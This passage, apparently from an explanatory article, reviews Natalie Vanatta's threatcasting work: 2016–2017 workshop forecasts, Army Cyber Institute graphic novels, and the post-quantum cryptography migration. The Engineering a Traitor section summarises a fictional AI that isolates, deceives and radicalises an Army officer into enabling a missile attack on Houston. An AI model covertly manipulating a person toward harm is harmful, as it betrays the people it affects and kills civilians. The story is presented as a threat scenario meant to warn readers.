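Vanatta published her view of the Tempe workshop, *Envisioning the Future to Empower Action*, in *IEEE Computer* in July 2017, two months before the full report. The article opens with a tweet that ends the world as we know it, but it recommends ordinary precautions. It advises people to learn to spot spear-phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to one victim) and companies to protect both their office computers and the systems that run their machinery. Vanatta acknowledges a role for government but focuses on what communities could do for themselves.

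She also conceded that engineers might find all this common sense, and argued that the stories were meant to educate everyone else. This case for threatcasting is more modest than the one about foreseeing Hiroshima, and stronger. Colonial Pipeline's intruders got in with the password to an old remote-access account that had no second login check, and trouble in the office computers stopped the flow of fuel. The right precautions were familiar in 2017, but someone had to persuade managers to pay for them. An experiment could test whether a story about 2027 does that better than an ordinary briefing.

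Vanatta also made a few forecasts in her talk at Tempe. The most precise was that chips would have transistors five nanometres wide by 2027. Manufacturers were selling "5-nanometre" chips by 2020, seven years earlier than she forecast, but such names no longer matched the size of any particular part, so the forecast is hard to check.

Vanatta also borrowed the idea of the "programmer archaeologist" from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky*. This person digs through layers of old code that nobody dares replace. She did not expect the job to exist by 2027 but thought the world was heading that way, with machines perhaps writing some of the code. Machines now write a great deal of code, which could add more layers on top of the old ones or make the old ones easier to replace.

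She has also discussed how AI could help defenders. Her GovCast interview covered how it could improve cyber risk management, according to GovCIO Media's summary.

### Limits of the comparison

Hindsight makes it easy to find hits when scoring these forecasts in 2026. One flag was "Amazon supply chain hacked". In June 2025, a cyberattack disrupted United Natural Foods, the main distributor for Amazon-owned Whole Foods, and left some of the chain's shelves empty. A generous scorer could count this as a hit, though few people in 2016 would have taken the flag to mean a grocery distributor.

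Correct forecasts can also be luck. One of the 2016 stories is set during the Games of the XXXIV Olympiad in Los Angeles, which are the 2028 Games. When the report came out, the city was bidding for the 2024 Games, and it won the 2028 Games only that September. The participants got the city and year right, but that doesn't show that threatcasting can predict Olympic hosts.

The organisers also did not ask a second group to list warning signs by another method, such as a survey of experts or ordinary brainstorming, so a correct forecast could be due to the method, the people in the room or that summer's newspapers. Some of the workshop's good ideas may also have come from one of its inputs, a set of scenarios for 2020 from the University of California, Berkeley.

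When a forecast threat doesn't occur, the result is also ambiguous, because a gate is meant to stop the threat. If a port improves its scanners and no bomb arrives, the forecast may have been wrong or the precaution may have worked.

A low score might not be a failure. ASU News' *Looking for trouble in all the right places* (2021) describes the goal of threatcasting as a wide range of threats, some of them "right on the edge of the impossible". At the 2016 workshop, the psychologist Steven Neuberg compared threat detection to a smoke alarm, which manufacturers set to go off too often because a false alarm is annoying but a missed fire can kill. By that reasoning, a precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $100 million loss is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1%. The workshops did not provide these costs or probabilities, so an official with a limited budget could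 not tell from the reports which threats to address first.

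## Graphic stories for commanders and the quantum computing threat

Vanatta and Johnson found that the workshops' technical reports did not always hold senior leaders' attention, even when the organisers reworked them as executive summaries or magazine articles. In their 2018 note, they wrote that leaders needed to "see and feel the future quickly". An officer without the time or inclination to read a report might still read a four-page comic and pass it on. They gave no readership figures, so their account rests on their own experience.

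The Army has trained soldiers with comics since the Second World War, including one on weapon maintenance during the Vietnam War, according to Suits's *New graphic novellas to educate Soldiers, families on future cyber threats* (2019). That precedent only partly supports the new comics, because soldiers can follow advice on cleaning a rifle but can't replace the Army's encryption if it is broken.

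It isn't clear that the comics were mainly for senior officials. Vanatta told *IEEE Spectrum* that the target was "junior soldiers and young officers", as quoted in WORLD's *Color of war*. Crowder (2018) likewise wrote in *Unfunny comics* that the institute particularly wanted to reach young soldiers.

### Engineering a Traitor

The 2017 Tempe workshop produced more than ten stories about AI surveillance and coercion, the first main threat in *The New Dogs of War*. In some, the AI stirred up vulnerable groups or nudged the behaviour of a whole generation. In others, spies or criminals used it. Vanatta and Johnson thought many senior leaders would find these stories unconvincing because their links to the military were indirect, so they kept the underlying threats and built a new story around an Army officer.

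*Engineering a Traitor* (Johnson, 2018) follows Captain Jake Roberts of the Corps of Engineers. Over a year, an AI arranges for his colleagues to exclude and secretly bully him, and for him to stop trusting his commanding officer. Eventually he connects a small device to a smart building's maintenance system, which somehow allows an undetected missile attack on Houston. Thousands of civilians die, and a court convicts him as a traitor.

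Scott's *These Army Graphic Novels Predict the Future of Cyber Warfare* described the manipulation in more detail. The attackers fill Roberts's news with despair and hijack his relatives' social media accounts to drive the family apart. Lonely and frustrated, he gives security information to a "friend" he has met online. The attackers then alter his own accounts to make him look like a radicalised terrorist. Scott identified the attackers as a militia, whereas WORLD called them foreign agents.

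The rewriting changed the threat as well as the setting. The bank programmer in the 2017 report knows that someone is blackmailing her, so she could use the whistleblower programme proposed in the report. Roberts doesn't know that anyone is steering him, so he has nothing to report. Someone else would have to notice that he was in trouble, and the afterword includes the question of where soldiers turn when life is going badly. The new plot also adds many details that no workshop group supplied, which make it more vivid but less likely.

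### Evidence that the comics changed anything

Vanatta told Scott that the comics were "starting as an experiment". She planned to show them to West Point instructors over the summer and see whether they would be useful in autumn lessons. No source found reports what the instructors decided, or compares comic readers with readers of an ordinary briefing.

Lieutenant Colonel Robert Ross, who led the institute's threatcasting project in 2019, told Suits that comics influenced their audiences more than technical reports did and helped leaders remember the lessons, but he offered no measurements to support this. The institute later sought three more graphic novels, on information warfare and weapons of mass destruction, according to Inside Defense.

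Searches found no case in which one of these stories changed a budget, a plan or a rule. The institute's stated aim was to start conversations, which almost any comic about a missile attack on Houston would do.

### Quantum Winter

Johnson's *Quantum Winter* (2018) begins after an adversary has acquired quantum computing much earlier than experts expected, and the United States doesn't know it has lost the race.

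A small team of technical soldiers has failed to take down some communications towers and is hiding in an old bunker. One of them is bleeding to death. Another turned on a screen, which apparently gave away their position. Attacks on the grid cause another brownout. The team doesn't have enough medical supplies, and the soldiers don't dare call for help in case the enemy triangulates them again. The cities are in lockdown because of looting and the "Bank Hack Riots".

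Then a volunteer rescue squad at Riverside, two miles away, sends a message that it has 15 casualties and needs help. The soldiers decide to run there without answering. In its last message, the squad reports that reinforcements have arrived and that the enemy can't locate it because its grid is dark. The dialogue ends with the wounded man unconscious.

The afterword asks what the United States could do to protect its information if it lost the race, how it should pursue encryption research for a "post-quantum" world, and which battlefield systems could counter an enemy with this advantage. It then calls for new "quantum proof" encryption.

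That work had already begun. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, launched a competition for such methods in 2016, according to CSIS's *Moving toward an All-of-the-Above Approach to Quantum Cybersecurity*. The comic could bring this known problem to a wider audience.

The afterword also predicts that the first country to achieve "quantum supremacy" could shift global hegemony in its favour. Physicists use that term for a much smaller achievement, in which a quantum computer does any task, useful or not, that is impractical for an ordinary computer. Google announced in 2019 that it had done this with a calculation that had no use in codebreaking, and there was no noticeable shift in global hegemony.

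### Who wrote it, and Vanatta's other work on cryptography

Johnson wrote *Quantum Winter*. Sandy Winkelman was creative director, Don Hudson and Kinsun Loh drew the art, and the afterword is unsigned. Vanatta's name appears under the introduction, a short paragraph on the purpose of science fiction prototypes that contains nothing about quantum computing. The same paragraph appears with her name in the Army Cyber Institute's *1000 Cuts* (2019) and *Insider Threat* (2019), so it was the series' standard text.

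By contrast, her introduction to the second edition of Johnson's *Engineering a Traitor* has two more paragraphs about insider threats, and part of that text also appears in her technical note with Johnson.

Searches found no other writing by Vanatta on quantum computing. Others covered the subject for Army readers. Morris (2015) introduced it in *Implications of Quantum Information Processing On Military Operations*, published in The Cyber Defense Review three years before the comic. Beshaj, Crislip and Russell (2022), two of whom worked at Vanatta's institute, wrote about quantum networks in *The Quantum Internet*. Quantum computing is therefore a very small part of her record, consisting of a general introduction to someone else's story.

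She did know cryptography well. Her doctoral dissertation, *Solving multi-variate polynomial equations in a finite field* (Vanatta, 2013), developed algebraic attacks on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric encryption method. She treated the cipher as a large system of equations and looked for faster ways to solve it. Her techniques performed about as well as trying every key, which does not threaten the cipher in practice, though she knew of no purely algebraic attack on AES that had done better. The abstract doesn't mention quantum computers.

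### What a quantum computer would break

Most secure connections use two kinds of cryptography. Public-key methods let two computers that have not communicated before agree on a secret key, and let people sign messages and software. Symmetric encryption then uses the agreed key to scramble the data. A large quantum computer would affect the two kinds very differently.

RSA is a common public-key method. Its public key contains a number N, which is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Shor's algorithm finds them by looking for a repeating cycle, the step that *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) calls order finding. It works as follows for N = 15:

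1. Pick a number, such as 7, and keep multiplying by it, recording only the remainder after division by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the cycle has length 4.
2. Take the remainder halfway through the cycle, which is 4.
3. Subtract 1 and add 1 to get 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

With larger numbers, the last step needs a quick extra calculation, and some starting numbers fail, so the user picks another. When N is hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer can do every step except finding the cycle, which a quantum computer could do efficiently. A version of the algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key family.

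Grover's algorithm speeds up the search for a symmetric key, but much less. AES-128 has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and Grover's algorithm would need about 2⁶⁴ steps, one after another, as *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) explains. If each step took a millionth of a second, which is very generous, the search would take

2⁶⁴ ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹³ seconds, or about 585,000 years.

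Splitting the search among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster, so it would still take about 585 years. AES-256 has a longer key, so the search would take far more time.

The comic's summary attributes the hacked banks to a world "with no encryption". That overstates the effect of quantum computing, although some of the story's events are plausible.

| In the story | Would a quantum computer cause it? |
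|---|---|
| Hackers get into the banks | It could, if the banks still used the old public-key methods |
| Attackers disrupt the power grid | It could help them forge signatures on software updates |
| The enemy locates the soldiers | It wouldn't need to, since armies have long traced radio signals |
| No encryption works | No, because strong symmetric encryption would survive |

Symmetric encryption helps only if the two sides shared the key safely. When a website and a browser agree on an AES key by a public-key method, an attacker can break that method and read the key without attacking AES. A military unit that loads its keys before a mission avoids this problem. The soldiers in the bunker could therefore have sent a message that the enemy couldn't read, but sending it might still have revealed their location.

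The adversary's behaviour is also odd, because a country that could read American messages would have good reason to keep that ability secret, as the Allies did after breaking Germany's Enigma cipher. Riots over hacked banks would prompt the United States to change its encryption.

### Why data is already at risk

An adversary can record an encrypted conversation now, including the exchange in which the two sides agree on a key, and store it until a large enough quantum computer exists. The adversary can then use Shor's algorithm to recover the key and decrypt the conversation. NIST calls this "harvest now, decrypt later", according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026).

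The risk depends on how long the information must stay secret. If a war plan sent in 2026 has to stay secret for 20 years, a quantum computer built before 2046 could do harm. New encryption protects later messages but not copies the adversary already holds.

Signatures carry a different risk, because nobody can forge them with a quantum computer until one exists. Patrick Manley of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called this "trust now, forge later" at an August 2026 summit covered in AFCEA's *The Real Threat of Quantum to Cryptography* (2026). He thought it could do more damage than harvesting, because an adversary could pose as a trusted source unnoticed.

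### Standards and deadlines

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards on 13 August 2024. One is for agreeing on keys and two are for digital signatures. They run on ordinary computers and rely on mathematical problems that Shor's algorithm isn't known to solve. The standards largely answer the afterword's question about research, but the government still has to install them.

The *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) from the Department of War, the name the Defense Department began using in 2025, sets the military's timetable. By 31 December 2030, every system must support post-quantum cryptography or be in the process of being phased out. By 31 December 2031, every system must use it, with some exceptions. The department must first list all the cryptography it uses. Its plans for battlefield systems include new tactical radios and data links.

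The strategy sensibly notes that adding new encryption makes a system resistant only if the system also stops using the vulnerable methods, because an attacker will otherwise target those. The strategy and the comic's afterword both call quantum computing an "existential threat", but nothing suggests that the comic influenced the strategy.

An executive order of 22 June 2026 set similar dates for the most important civilian federal systems (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*). They must switch their key agreement by the end of 2030 and their signatures by the end of 2031, according to *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*. It makes sense to switch key agreement first, since harvesting is a danger now and forgery is not. New purchases for national security systems have an earlier deadline, 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes'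 *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026).

### Disagreement over timing

Giordano (2026), who directs a centre on future warfare at the National Defense University, argued in *Quantum Technologies, Part Two* that quantum computers aren't advanced enough for immediate military use. He estimated that large, reliable machines that could reshape cryptography were 16 to 30 years away. He thought the more realistic danger over the next 5 to 15 years was that the United States would be too slow to change its encryption.

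At the August summit, Constanza Vidal Bustamante of the Center for a New American Security said that timelines were shortening because hardware, error correction and the codebreaking algorithms were all improving. Recent estimates of the machine required support her on the algorithms. In 2019, researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and eight hours. Several estimates from 2026 are far lower:

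- *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives about half a million qubits for a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. The attack would take minutes.
- *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) describes a machine built from atoms.
- Pappalardo (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimated that about 23,000 qubits of a special type could break 2,048-bit RSA in just over three days, assuming that they never suffer one of the two main kinds of error.

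These figures don't form a single trend, because the designs assume different hardware and the smaller machines usually take longer. Nobody is known to have built any of these machines. But the estimates based on comparable hardware have also fallen steeply, which makes Giordano's longest dates look less safe for planning.

Both analysts want the government to change its encryption now, so their disagreement matters less for policy than it first appears. *Quantum Winter* can't settle their disagreement because its setting is given only as "in the future". Threatcasting's usual ten-year horizon would place the story in 2028, two years before the military's first deadline.

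Lynn (2026), in *What's With The Sudden Sense Of Urgency About 'Q-Day'?*, reported in December that technology companies had begun urging a faster switch to new encryption after AI developers gave the US government new findings about current cryptography. Manley had already noted that Anthropic's models could find weaknesses in earlier candidates for the new standards. The replacements could therefore also have flaws, which ordinary computers might exploit. Membrey (2026), in *AI and encryption*, advises organisations to switch now but not to rely on the new encryption alone. One option is to combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both.
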